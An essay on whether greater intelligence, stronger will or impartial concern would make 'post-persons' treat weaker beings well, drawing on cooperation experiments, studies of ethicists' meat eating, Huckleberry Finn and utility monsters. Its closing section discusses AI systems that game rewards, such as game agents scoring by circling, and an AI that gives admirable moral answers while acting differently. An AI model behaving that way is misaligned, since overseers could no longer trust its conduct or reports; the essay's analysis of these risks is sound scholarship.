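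The main game was the prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. After each round, the same two players had a 75% chance of facing each other again. The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. With experience, the high-scoring groups came to cooperate between 80% and 90% of the time, while the low-scoring groups stayed at about 40%.

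The difference seems to come from foresight. A player who defects against a cooperative partner immediately gains 2 points, but loses 23 points in every later round if the partner then keeps defecting, and on average three more rounds followed. Members of the low-scoring groups were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated, which Proto and colleagues compare to knowing a rule but neglecting to follow it. The researchers conclude that "subjects of higher intelligence are not unconditional cooperators". When they cut the chance of another round to 50%, most of the high-scoring groups cooperated no more than the others. The abler players were also no more likely to say that they cooperated because it was right.

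Now suppose that your partner can't defect. Cooperating gives you 48 points in every round and defecting gives you 50, so you do better by always defecting. A player clever enough to see why cooperation is the better strategy in the original game will also see that it isn't in this one. Hens are in roughly the same position as your partner, and so would we be if post-persons had no reason to fear us. Foresight gives an agent a reason to cooperate only with those who can punish it. If anything, it would help post-persons work out which of us they could safely exploit.

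When Proto and colleagues mixed the groups, the more able players did not exploit the others. Both groups earned more, and their earnings ended up close together. But these players did not know who was less able. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*) ran similar games with 430 students in Germany and showed some of them how their own test scores compared with their partners'. In the prisoner's dilemma, which 100 of them played, students who knew that they had the higher score were about 12 percentage points less likely to open by cooperating. The effect was larger when the gap in scores was wide. Their less able partners earned less as a result.

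The abler students may have doubted that their partners understood the game, which is different from despising them. In a second game, the two players had to settle on one of two outcomes, each favouring a different player. Abler students who knew their partners' scores pushed harder for the outcome they preferred when the two were not too unequal, but stopped pushing when they were very unequal. Lambrecht and colleagues suspect they stopped because the less able players had too much to lose and would not give in, in which case the less able players' willingness to resist protected them.

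A fairer test of restraint is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. Chia-Ching Chen and colleagues (2013) found that students with higher scores on the maths part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, gave away more, but students with higher grades gave away less. It is hard to conclude much from these mixed results, and the recipients were other people rather than animals.

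### Beyond the human range

The human evidence weakly supports Harris's view. More able people are slightly more likely to be vegetarian and to feel warmly towards disadvantaged groups. They are also better at correcting a bias when someone points it out. But many biases in favour of one's own side seem to be as strong in more able people as in anyone else, and deliberation can strengthen the belief that humans matter more than animals.

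We can't infer from this how a much more intelligent being would behave. On the lower estimate from Gale and colleagues, the odds of giving up meat rise by a fifth for every 15 IQ points. If that trend continued, people would need an IQ of about 350 before half of them gave up meat, or about 240 on the higher estimate. These figures are meaningless because IQ scores describe how people compare with one another, and nobody has a score of 350.

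Harris could reply that all humans reason badly by the standards of post-persons, so a weak trend among us might become a strong one at higher levels of ability, just as water that doesn't boil at 80 degrees boils at 100. That is possible, but the trend might equally disappear or reverse. The more able people in the studies score a few points higher on a test than the others, and they share the same emotions, the same laws and usually the same neighbours. A post-person might differ from us in all of these.

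Enhancement would also raise ability without the experiences that usually come with it. If clever children stop eating meat because they go to university and make vegetarian friends, a pill that raised someone's intelligence at forty would not provide those friends. What enhanced people learned would depend on the company they kept, and in a society where educated people despised some group, the most intelligent might be the quickest to learn to despise it too.

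Power is probably the greatest difference between post-persons and the abler people in these studies, who were mostly students and survey respondents with little control over the other participants. Their warmth towards the weak and coldness towards the strong may partly come from not thinking of themselves as strong. Post-persons would gain power over us along with intelligence, and no study of human test scores has examined what happens when one group gains both at once.

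## Whether acting on one's moral beliefs protects the weak

Rakić's post-persons always do what they believe they ought to do. Whether they would treat the weak better than we do depends partly on how often people now harm the weak against their own moral beliefs. It also depends on how often people are kinder to the weak than they believe they should be, because post-persons would never do this.

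### How far ethics professors follow their own advice

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, who think about right and wrong for a living, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The survey covered eight issues, including eating meat, giving to charity and answering students' emails. The ethicists had stricter views on some of these issues but did not behave significantly better on any of them.

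Opinion and conduct differed most clearly over meat. An earlier draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), gives the details. The questions covered only meat from mammals, such as beef and pork.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating it as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
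| Ate it at that meal, among those who rated it bad | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| Ate it at that meal, among the rest | 52% | 37% | 51% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the difference in the share of each group that had eaten it at dinner was small enough to be due to chance. Beliefs still had some connection with conduct. Ethicists who condemned eating meat were about half as likely as other ethicists to have eaten it at dinner, and none of the twelve professors who gave it the worst possible rating had done so.

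We can estimate from these figures that if nobody ate meat against their own judgement, the share of ethicists who had eaten it would fall from 37% to about 21%. Among professors outside philosophy, it would fall only from 45% to about 41%, because few of them thought eating meat was wrong. Pigs would gain much more if those professors came to think it was wrong, even if they then lapsed as often as the ethicists do.

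Even these estimates probably exaggerate the effect of weak will. Someone who thinks that regularly eating meat is somewhat bad can have a steak once a month without acting against that belief. On the other hand, some professors seem to have understated how much meat they ate. Of those who said they ate it once a week, 21% had eaten it the evening before, when we would expect at most one in seven, or about 14%.

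Schwitzgebel and Rust measured directly how often professors answered emails from students. They sent each professor up to three messages that seemed to come from students, who depend on their professors and can't do much if one ignores them. Professors who thought it bad not to consistently answer students' emails replied to 63% of the messages, and the others replied to 61%. Some professors probably forgot to reply, and a stronger will might not prevent that.

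Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in 2019 with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than their colleagues on most issues, but meat was an exception. Only 24% of ethicists had eaten it at their last meal, compared with about 40% of each of the other groups. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022) found that just five of 368 professors in mainland China considered eating meat morally bad. Chinese ethicists reported eating it at fewer meals a week than professors outside philosophy (5.16 against 6.62), but the groups did not detectably differ in what they had eaten at their last dinner. Only 8% of the professors contacted replied, so the sample may be unusual. If it is even roughly representative, getting Chinese professors to act on their moral beliefs would do almost nothing to protect animals raised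 for meat, since hardly any of them believe that eating meat is wrong.

### Changing the belief instead

Someone who eats bacon but believes it is wrong can stop acting against that belief by giving up either the bacon or the belief. Schwitzgebel and Rust use the term "rationalization view" for the idea that moral reflection leads people to change their beliefs to fit their behavior. In the more worrying version of this view, people who are good at moral argument use that skill to excuse things they would otherwise have felt too guilty to do.

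Schwitzgebel and Rust found little sign that ethicists had brought their moral beliefs and their conduct closer together by changing either one. The correlation between belief and conduct across all the issues was about 0.16 for ethicists and 0.15 for both other groups. But ethicists have only ordinary human minds. If a drug made it unbearable to act against one's own judgement, many people who took it might find it easier to revise the judgement than to change their behaviour, which would end their akrasia without helping the animals.

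Rakić's post-persons might avoid this rationalization, since he also expects them to understand morality better. But then their understanding would protect the weak from it, and willpower would matter only once the post-persons had that understanding.

### What one class changed

Surveys can't show whether giving someone a new moral belief changes what she does, so Schwitzgebel, Singer and the philosopher Brad Cokelet ran an experiment, reported in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). Singer and Cokelet expected students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel, who had researched what ethics professors ate, expected no detectable difference.

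The experiment involved 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, and debated it for fifty minutes. The other groups did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity. Students could also watch a video on their topic. The researchers later obtained records of 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students had made on campus with their dining cards.

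Before the class, 52% of purchases costing at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity. The students who had studied meat were also more likely to agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical (43% versus 29%). Almost none of them became vegetarians, but many seem to have bought a little less meat, and the effect showed no sign of fading over the following weeks.

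That is a large change for less than an hour of discussion, but it isn't clear that the students were acting on a new belief. Their opinions about factory-farmed meat correlated only weakly (−0.13) with the share of their purchases that contained meat, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Even the students who said they planned to avoid such meat didn't avoid it much more than the others. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence had mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger role. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were vegetarians, and some told their students so.

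The researchers had not been able to assign students entirely at random, and the psychologist Nina Strohminger told the magazine that she could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups. Another measure showed no effect. When the researchers gave students vouchers for a campus restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes, just 10% of those who used them in each group chose a meal without meat. But other evidence supports the main result. In 2020, a separate team led by Andrew Jalil found that students bought less meat after learning about the ethics of eating it. In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read and discuss Rachels, and showed half of them a video of factory farms. Faunalytics, an organisation that summarizes research for animal advocates, reports that the students' purchases changed as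 well as their opinions.

If Schwitzgebel is right about social influence, the students treated animals better mainly because they had met people who did, not because they had heard a better argument or developed a stronger will. The result is hopeful for animals, but the same students might have gone back to buying burgers if their next teacher had mocked vegetarians.

### Huckleberry Finn and Himmler

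In his 1974 essay *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discusses the reverse case, in which someone's conduct is kinder than his moral beliefs. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a white boy, is helping Jim escape from slavery on a raft down the Mississippi. As they approach free territory, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him, because he believes that Jim is the property of Miss Watson, who has never harmed Huck. He is shocked when Jim says he will get somebody to steal his children if their owner won't sell them.

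Huck sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Jim, who doesn't know this, calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. When two men looking for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, Huck can't bring himself to tell the truth and says he is white. He then despises himself for being weak. Later, he faces a similar choice and makes what the critic Neil Schmitz calls a "decision to endure damnation for Jim's sake".

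Bennett says that Huck learned a bad morality from a slaveholding society, and that it conflicts with his sympathy for his friend Jim. Huck can give reasons for betraying Jim but none for protecting him. If he had acted on his moral beliefs, as Rakić's post-persons always do, Jim would have gone back to slavery.

Bennett contrasts him with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. In October 1943 Himmler told a group of SS generals that most of them knew what it was like to see a hundred corpses lying together, or five hundred, or a thousand. He praised them for having endured this and, as he saw it, remained decent. Bennett takes Himmler to have felt some sympathy for his victims and to have overridden it for the sake of his principles. The speech is poor evidence of what Himmler felt, because he had reason to present mass murder to his officers as a painful duty. But it does show what he wanted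 from them. He complained that Germans approved of exterminating the Jews in general, but that each then had one decent Jew he wanted to spare. Himmler saw this as a failure to live up to their beliefs. That failure gave a Jew who knew one of these people some chance of surviving.

Bennett's third example is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who believed that sinners deserved to burn in hell for ever. Bennett judges his conscience even worse than Himmler's because Edwards doesn't seem to have felt any pity that his principles had to overcome. Many people will find this judgement hard to accept, since Edwards didn't kill anyone, but the comparison shows two ways in which an agent can lack akrasia. It may feel sympathy and always overrule it when it conflicts with duty, or it may feel no sympathy at all.

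Bennett thinks we should keep our principles but check them against our sympathies, and change a principle that clashes with them badly enough. He doesn't recommend relying on sympathy alone, because it comes and goes and can be mistaken. A father who has to give his daughter a painful treatment, for example, needs something firmer than pity to keep him going. Huck never checks his principles against his sympathies. He decides he is no good at morality and gives it up, without asking whether something is wrong with the morality he was taught.

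An agent with a perfect will could follow Bennett's advice as long as it still had sympathies and treated them as a sign that it might be wrong, but not if it had overcome weakness of will by losing the feelings that conflicted with its judgement. Anyone designing a treatment for weakness of will should therefore try to preserve those feelings, even though weakening them would often be the easier way to make a person consistent.

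### Why acting against one's judgement can be right

Bennett treats Huck's sympathy as a feeling with no argument behind it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. In her view, a person's judgment about what is best is just one of their beliefs, and it may leave out much of what they know. They can respond to the rest without putting it into words.

In a 2000 paper, Arpaly describes Emily, a student who is convinced that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she becomes restless and unhappy. Her unhappiness responds to real features of her situation that make the course wrong for her, though she couldn't list them. When she leaves, she thinks she has given in to an irrational impulse. Arpaly thinks Emily has acted more rationally than she would have by staying, because her feelings reflected more of the evidence than her judgement did.

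Arpaly applies similar reasoning to Huck in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). Huck has spent weeks on a raft with Jim and has seen him hope, worry and miss his children. This is evidence that Jim is a person like Huck, and Huck has begun to treat him as one, although he still believes that Jim is Miss Watson's property. So when Huck protects him, he is responding to the facts that make it right to do so, and he deserves praise even though he thinks he is doing wrong. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call this inverse akrasia.

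By contrast, someone might fail to report Jim because he couldn't be bothered to paddle ashore. He would deserve no praise, although Jim would be just as safe that evening. Jim would have less reason to trust him the next day, when the men might come to the raft and make it easy to report him.

None of this makes weakness of will a good policy. Nobody can decide to act against her judgement only when it is mistaken, because she would already have changed any judgement she knew was mistaken. Huck can't tell his own case from ordinary weakness of will, because sparing Jim feels to him like a failure of will.

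A defender of enhancement could say that a being with better judgement would not need inverse akrasia. It would notice the evidence that Huck took in only half-consciously, and would conclude that Jim should be free. That may be true if ignorance is what limits its judgement. But slaveholders had far more opportunity than Huck to observe the people they enslaved, and many of them believed what was profitable for them to believe. A more intelligent being with something to gain from us could make the same mistake, and if it also had a perfect will, it would always act on that mistake.

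### A simple model

A small calculation shows how belief and willpower interact. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose an agent has two options, one right and one wrong. It correctly identifies the right one with probability *p*, and it does whatever it thinks right with probability *c*. It can do the right thing by judging correctly and following its judgement, or by judging wrongly and failing to follow it. The chance that it acts rightly is therefore

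*pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).

Suppose an agent's moral judgment is right with probability *p*, and the agent acts on it with probability *c*. If *p* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.6, the agent acts rightly with probability 0.54, which includes the times it acts against a mistaken judgment and so does the right thing. Removing akrasia, or weakness of will, raises *c* to 1 and the chance of acting rightly to 0.70. If *p* is 0.3, the same change lowers that chance from 0.46 to 0.30. If *p* is 0.5, willpower makes no difference. In this model, a stronger will helps when the agent's judgment is usually right and does harm when it is usually wrong.

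An agent may also be right about some beings more often than others. Imagine that 90% of its decisions concern its equals, about whom it is right nine times out of ten, perhaps because they complain when it is wrong. The other 10% concern weaker beings, about whom it is right only three times out of ten. If *c* rises from 0.6 to 1, the share of all its decisions in which the agent acts rightly rises from about 57% to 84%. Its overall record would be much better, but it would treat the weaker beings rightly in only 30% of the decisions about them, down from 46%.

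In the model, the agent is equally likely to lapse whether its belief is right or wrong. This assumption is often false. Rakić kept his seat on the bus because he was tired, and people usually lapse when doing right would require some sacrifice. The strong sacrifice nothing by following a false belief that the weak don't matter, so selfish people will hardly ever lapse from it. Suppose an agent follows its correct beliefs 60% of the time and its mistaken ones always. With *p* at 0.3, it acts rightly in only 18% of cases. Removing akrasia raises this to 30%, so a stronger will helps the weak even though the agent is usually wrong about them.

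Lapses like Huck's have the opposite effect. If an agent's moral beliefs are correct in 30% of cases, and it always follows the correct ones but is too soft-hearted to follow 40% of the mistaken ones, it acts rightly in 58% of cases. Removing its akrasia would lower this to 30%. So we need to know what causes an agent's lapses as well as how often its beliefs are right.

### Mistaken beliefs about those who can't answer back

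If Singer is right about animals, most people's beliefs about them are badly mistaken. Most of the professors outside philosophy saw nothing wrong with eating meat, and the animals had no say in that view. Post-persons could likewise form mistaken beliefs about us without giving us a say.

Animals now get little protection from inverse akrasia. Few people who think eating pork is fine feel too sorry for the pig to eat it, because somebody else killed it out of sight. If they had to kill it themselves, they might be unable to. People who eat meat despite believing it is wrong do so mostly because they like the taste. Removing akrasia would therefore probably help farm animals slightly, as the figures for the professors suggest, but most of their treatment would stay the same.

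Persecuted people have sometimes depended on others failing to act on their moral beliefs. Suppose ten officials all wrongly believe that they should hand over a fugitive. Any one of them could help her escape, and each has a 10% chance of being too soft-hearted to do what he believes is right. If they decide independently, she has about a 65% chance of finding help. If they always act on their beliefs, nobody will help her. But weakness of will can also get people killed, since an official who knows he should protect her may still betray her for a reward.

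How much we would lose if post-persons were free of akrasia thus depends partly on whether they would feel sorry for us. Huck changed his mind in the canoe because he had lived with Jim and could hear him calling. Post-persons who managed human affairs from a distance, as most of us deal with pigs, might feel little pity for us. Those who lived among us might feel a lot, and if their beliefs about us were wrong, we would be safer if they sometimes acted on that pity instead.

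## Whether impartial concern protects the weak

Post-persons who always acted on their moral beliefs would be less dangerous to us if they believed that our interests counted as much as their own. But a being can count everyone's interests equally and still harm some individuals to help others. A doctor might treat strangers' children as carefully as her own and still be willing to kill a healthy patient whose organs could save five others. Her patients would be in danger even though she has no bias against any of them.

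Classical utilitarians accept both impartial concern and, at least in principle, a willingness to kill, because they think the right act is whichever one produces the most total well-being, with everyone's counting equally. But people can hold either attitude without the other. Many think that we should care about everyone and also that there are things we may not do to anyone, however much good would result. Others would readily sacrifice a stranger without caring much about the world's welfare.

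### Measuring the two attitudes separately

Psychologists have mostly studied utilitarian thinking with dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. People with psychopathic traits are more likely to approve of pushing him, which is odd if approval shows concern for everyone's welfare. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argue that this is because the dilemmas measure only a willingness to harm. Their questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, measures both that willingness and concern for everyone's welfare.

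The researchers started with 94 statements, asked eleven moral philosophers (including Singer) to review them, and tested 77 on 960 people online. The final scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five are about impartial beneficence, such as whether we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one or care equally about all human beings. The other four are about instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds.

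The two sets of answers had little to do with each other. The correlation between them was 0.04 in the first sample and 0.14 in a second sample of 282 people. The second group also answered other questions, and their answers correlated with the two parts of the scale as follows:

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Psychopathic traits | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
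| Identifying with all of humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Share of an imaginary $100 bonus given to charity | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Enjoyment of hard thinking | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

These results are fairly encouraging for the weak, because people with more empathic concern cared more about everyone and were less willing to sacrifice anyone. An enhancement that strengthened this concern might have both effects. The last row gives Harris less support, because people who liked thinking hard were no more impartial than others, though people who like thinking hard aren't necessarily good at it.

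The separation isn't complete, however. When Kahane and colleagues gave the same people three dilemmas like the one on the footbridge, those who scored higher on impartial beneficence thought the sacrifice somewhat less wrong. None of the five statements about impartial beneficence mentions animals, so someone could agree strongly with all of them and still buy eggs from battery hens. Some evidence suggests that the attitude does extend to animals, since high scorers were also more critical of a person who refused to make a sacrifice to prevent harm to them.

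Moral philosophers answered very differently. Among 81 of them, about half graduate students, the correlation between the two parts of the scale was 0.75. Kahane's team had deliberately recruited from institutes that leaned towards utilitarianism and others that leaned against it, which probably made the correlation larger than it would be among philosophers in general. Even so, the result suggests that people who have worked their moral views into a system are more likely to accept both attitudes or reject both. If post-persons resembled philosophers more than online volunteers, those who cared most about everybody might also be the most willing to sacrifice an unenhanced person.

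### Rights for people, totals for animals

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered a view he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, people have rights that protect them from sacrifice for the greater good, but we may do to animals whatever produces the most happiness overall. Nozick didn't endorse it, but other philosophers have found it intuitive. Shelly Kagan, for example, suspects that most people would kill one rabbit if that were the only way to save five. If superior beings drew a similar line between themselves and us, they might care a good deal about human happiness but still be willing to sacrifice some humans for the sake of others.

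Caviola, Kahane and colleagues tested whether people think about animals this way in ten studies with 4,662 participants in total (*Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people?*). *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola 2022) describes one of these studies in detail. In it, 918 people imagined that a virus was about to kill 100 individuals, and that scientists could develop a vaccine only by infecting ten healthy members of the same species, who would die. Participants rated infecting the ten from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). The average rating was 2.85 for humans, 4.33 for pandas and 4.85 for pigs.

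In the same study, 65% of participants said that it was never right to kill ten humans, however many others it would save, but only 25% said this about pigs. The rest gave the smallest number of lives saved that would justify killing ten, which averaged 201 for humans and 51 for pigs.

People are much readier to sacrifice animals than humans, but they don't only count the lives saved. A strict utilitarian would kill ten pigs to save eleven similar ones. Kahane and Caviola conclude that most people also accept rules against harming animals, but that these rules are weaker for animals they value less. In another study, people even seemed slightly reluctant to destroy ten paintings or chairs to save a hundred. A study of 124 people separated the reluctance to harm a few from the wish to save many. The reluctance was much weaker for animals than for humans, while the wish was about equally strong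 for both.

Most of these choices were hypothetical, and the answers depend on the details. When the researchers asked a different group, only 46.5% said that it was never right to kill ten humans. But one study involved real money. The researchers falsely told 208 students in Oxford that the university was planning painful experiments to develop a medicine for thousands of sick individuals. Some students read that the experiments would use 50 human infants and the medicine would be for infants, while others read the same about young pigs. The students could give part of their £3 fee to a group opposing the research. On average, they gave 52p to protect the infants and 21p to protect the pigs.

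If post-persons thought about us as these participants thought about pigs, we would have some protection, but not much. They would sacrifice one of us to save about five others. They would probably also sacrifice us to save themselves, since 83.8% of participants in one study thought it right to kill ten pigs to save 100 humans, and only 4.2% thought it right to kill ten humans to save 100 pigs. Agar's worry is much the same as a possibility Nozick raised, that humans might have a middle rank in which nobody may sacrifice us for one another but higher beings may sacrifice us for themselves.

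An impartial being might not share these attitudes, since part of the difference seems to depend on species alone. Participants thought it more wrong to kill ten patients in a permanent vegetative state to save 100 such patients than to kill ten puppies to save 100 puppies, although they knew the patients could no longer feel anything. But removing this bias would make us safer only if the being gave everyone the strong rights that people now give to humans. It would also be impartial to give everyone the weak rights that people now give to pigs.

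### When equal weight favours the stronger

Post-persons who gave each unit of our well-being the same weight as a unit of their own might still leave us with nothing if they could get more well-being than us out of the same resources. Nozick imagined such beings, which he called utility monsters, as an objection to utilitarianism. They gain enormously more from any sacrifice than its victims lose, so utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone else to them.

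Suppose a human and a superior being have ten rations of food between them. The human gets 10 units of well-being from each ration and the superior being gets 50. If they share the food equally, their total well-being is 50 + 250 = 300 units. If the superior being eats all of it, the total is 500. A utilitarian would therefore let the human starve, even though each unit of well-being counts the same whoever has it.

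Among humans, the same kind of calculation usually favours those who have less. A tenth loaf of bread benefits someone much less than the first, so moving bread from the well fed to the hungry increases the total benefit. The superior being in the example never gets full. Even if each ration benefited it slightly less than the last, the tenth might still benefit it more than the first would benefit the human.

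Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that people might one day create such beings in the form of conscious computer programs. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being. A super-beneficiary need not have a higher moral status than ours, so their argument would hold even if Buchanan is right that no being can outrank a person. They assume, however, that a suitably designed program could be conscious, which many philosophers doubt.

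Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways in which digital minds could surpass us. These minds might need no housing or medicine, and they might think thousands of times faster than we do, which would give them far more experience in a year. Their designers could also give them more pleasure than evolution gave us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an animal in a fire can lose all its future offspring within moments, but no single meal can add nearly as many. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and a designer would not have to do the same.

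They imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, providing 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. If a month of each were equally good, a utilitarian who was short of energy would let the human die.

The essay *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse one being outweighing us with many beings outweighing us together. The difference matters to anyone who compares individuals' claims one at a time instead of adding up their gains and losses. On that view, if a thousand digital minds each had as much to lose as one human, the human's claim would be as strong as any one of theirs, but a single mind with a thousand times as much to lose would have a stronger claim than the human.

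Shulman and Bostrom also argue that people who reject utilitarianism would face similar problems. Suppose a government pays everyone the same basic income, and digital minds can copy themselves in minutes. The payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live on, though a digital mind could still manage on it. If everyone also had one vote, the digital minds could outvote us on any change to the system. We could lose our livelihoods under rules that most people now consider fair, without anyone attacking or robbing us.

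As a compromise, Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. This would be almost as good for total well-being as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It might also be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because they expect digital minds to make the world vastly richer. A utilitarian who was certain of the theory would have no reason to give us even 0.01%, unless we were useful or could cause trouble. But one who thought the theory might be mistaken could give us that share as a precaution, since it would take so little from the super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be harder to make the agreement last once the digital minds were much stronger than us.

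### What would protect the weaker party

Nozick's own solution was to treat rights as limits on what anyone may do, regardless of total welfare. A utility monster then may not kill a person or take her food, however much it would gain. Such rights would protect us from being used in experiments, but they might not guarantee us food. If superior beings acquired all the farmland through honest trade, they could refuse to sell us any food without violating rights of this kind.

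Rights that can be overridden in an emergency would protect us even less. Some participants in the vaccine study accepted killing ten humans to save 201. If they were counting lives, a superior being's life would count as one. But if the size of the loss prevented justifies the killing, saving a single being with 201 times as much to lose as a human would be enough. So a right that is very secure among humans might be easy to override once such beings existed.

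Parfit discussed a different basis for protection, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. One simple way to apply it is to add up the square roots of everyone's well-being instead of the well-being itself. Raising someone from 0 to 1 then counts as much as raising someone else from 100 to 121. The best division of the ten rations in the example would now give the human about 1.7.

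That is better than starving, but the human's share shrinks as the superior's advantage grows. If the superior benefits *k* times as much as the human from each ration, the human's share under this rule is 1/(*k* + 1). That is a sixth when *k* is 5, as in the example, but less than 1% when *k* is 120. Someone who cared only about making the worst off as well off as possible would instead give the human more than eight of the ten rations, since both would then be equally well off. How much we would get therefore depends on how much priority the worse off have.

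The weaker party may also not be the worse off. Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners might delete digital minds as soon as better versions come out. A mind that could live for centuries but faces deletion after a week might have a stronger claim to more life than a human who has already enjoyed fifty years. Giving priority to the worse off would then favour the digital mind, even if it were much more intelligent.

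Other philosophers base protection on power itself. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argued that we have special responsibilities to those who are particularly vulnerable to our choices. A lifeguard has a greater duty to a drowning swimmer than someone watching on television does. On this view, beings that controlled our food and air would owe us more than we owe one another. This helps us, because their duty would grow with the danger. But farmers have almost complete power over their hens, and few people think farmers owe hens more than they owe their neighbours. Such a duty could also limit our freedom, because those who look after others often make decisions for them, as parents do for young children.

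### Who would decide what is good for us

Crutchfield expects post-persons to intervene when we mistake our own interests, and he welcomes some of this. He thinks our lives would be better if we were less biased, made fewer choices that lead to chronic disease and chose better political systems. But a much wiser being might also think we were mistaken in most of our choices about food and many of our choices about whom to marry, and intervene in those too.

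In *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Wikler considered whether such interference could be just. Most societies let guardians make some decisions for adults with serious intellectual disabilities, to protect them from harm. If a large difference in ability justifies this, people with greatly enhanced minds might be justified in making decisions for the rest of us.

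The obvious reply is that anyone competent to manage her own affairs has the right to do so, even if a cleverer person could manage them better. But Wikler pointed out that the threshold for competence depends on how difficult a society makes ordinary life. For example, a woman who can handle a simple bank account might need a guardian in a world where every account came with contracts written for people three times as intelligent, even though she was as able as before. Enhanced people could avoid this by keeping some things simple for us, as we build ramps for people who use wheelchairs. An impartial utilitarian would do so only if the benefit to us outweighed the inconvenience to everyone else.

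One reason for letting people make their own decisions is that they usually know their own interests best. This reason would no longer hold if post-persons could predict better than we could what would make us happy. But making decisions can also be part of what makes a life worth living. Similarly, choosing the moves is part of playing chess, even for someone who would win more games by letting a computer choose them.

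Sparrow worries that people who are morally better, not just cleverer, might get more votes. He thinks that reliably identifying such people would profoundly challenge the ideal of political equality. In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the educated. A common objection to such schemes is that the educated would use their votes to benefit themselves. That objection wouldn't apply to people known to be fairer than everyone else, so they would have a better claim to rule than the educated people Mill favored.

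The political philosopher David Estlund has argued that knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone authority over others. A friend who is much better with money may offer advice, but she has no right to take your bank card, and this seems true even if she is also kinder and more honest than you. Estlund's argument helps with Sparrow's worry, because we could accept that post-persons were our moral superiors and still deny that they were entitled to govern us.

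But this would protect us only if post-persons agreed with Estlund. An impartial utilitarian would take the card whenever that did more good than harm, counting your annoyance as part of the harm. An equally impartial friend who believed in rights would warn you and then let you waste the money. Both would care about your interests as much as their own, so whether impartiality protects the weak depends on which moral theory the impartial person holds.

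## Whether the argument carries over to artificial agents

Most writers on moral enhancement have in mind people who already care about others and might come to care more, or to reason better about it. An impartial doctor who would kill one patient to save five others, for example, still cares about patients. An AI system doesn't start out as a person, so each reason for expecting enhanced humans to treat the weak well has to be checked again before anyone relies on it for AI.

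### Where an AI's aims come from

An enhancement leaves most of a person as she was. If a drug made her a better reasoner, she would still have the sympathies she grew up with, and Harris could expect her to apply them more consistently. Developers have to train any such concern into an AI system. Dung points out that most advanced systems go through some form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn more reward. Developers choose what earns the reward, and they can train a system to excel at earning almost any kind. Systems that play video games often find ways to score points without playing the game as intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely. More training of this kind would make such a system better at scoring, but no closer to playing as intended.

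Harris's best examples are people who already cared about the victims but were wrong about the facts, like the surgeons who thought newborn babies hardly felt pain. If a system's only aim is a high score, correcting its factual mistakes won't make it care about anyone. Dung admits this reasoning has gaps. Nobody knows whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real tasks from just any reward, and some philosophers deny that systems trained only to match examples have goals at all.

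Language models are a mixed case, because developers first train them to predict huge amounts of human writing and then use rewards to shape their behaviour. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, the company says it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of this training. Such a model has learned a great deal about human concern, but it has learned about human cruelty from the same writing, and it can know what concern is like without having any.

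### Weakness of will without a body

Rakić kept his seat on the bus because he was tired. An AI doesn't get tired and has no appetite, but it could still develop something like akrasia. Training might reward it for what it says about right and wrong and, separately, for completing tasks. It could then give admirable moral answers but act quite differently.

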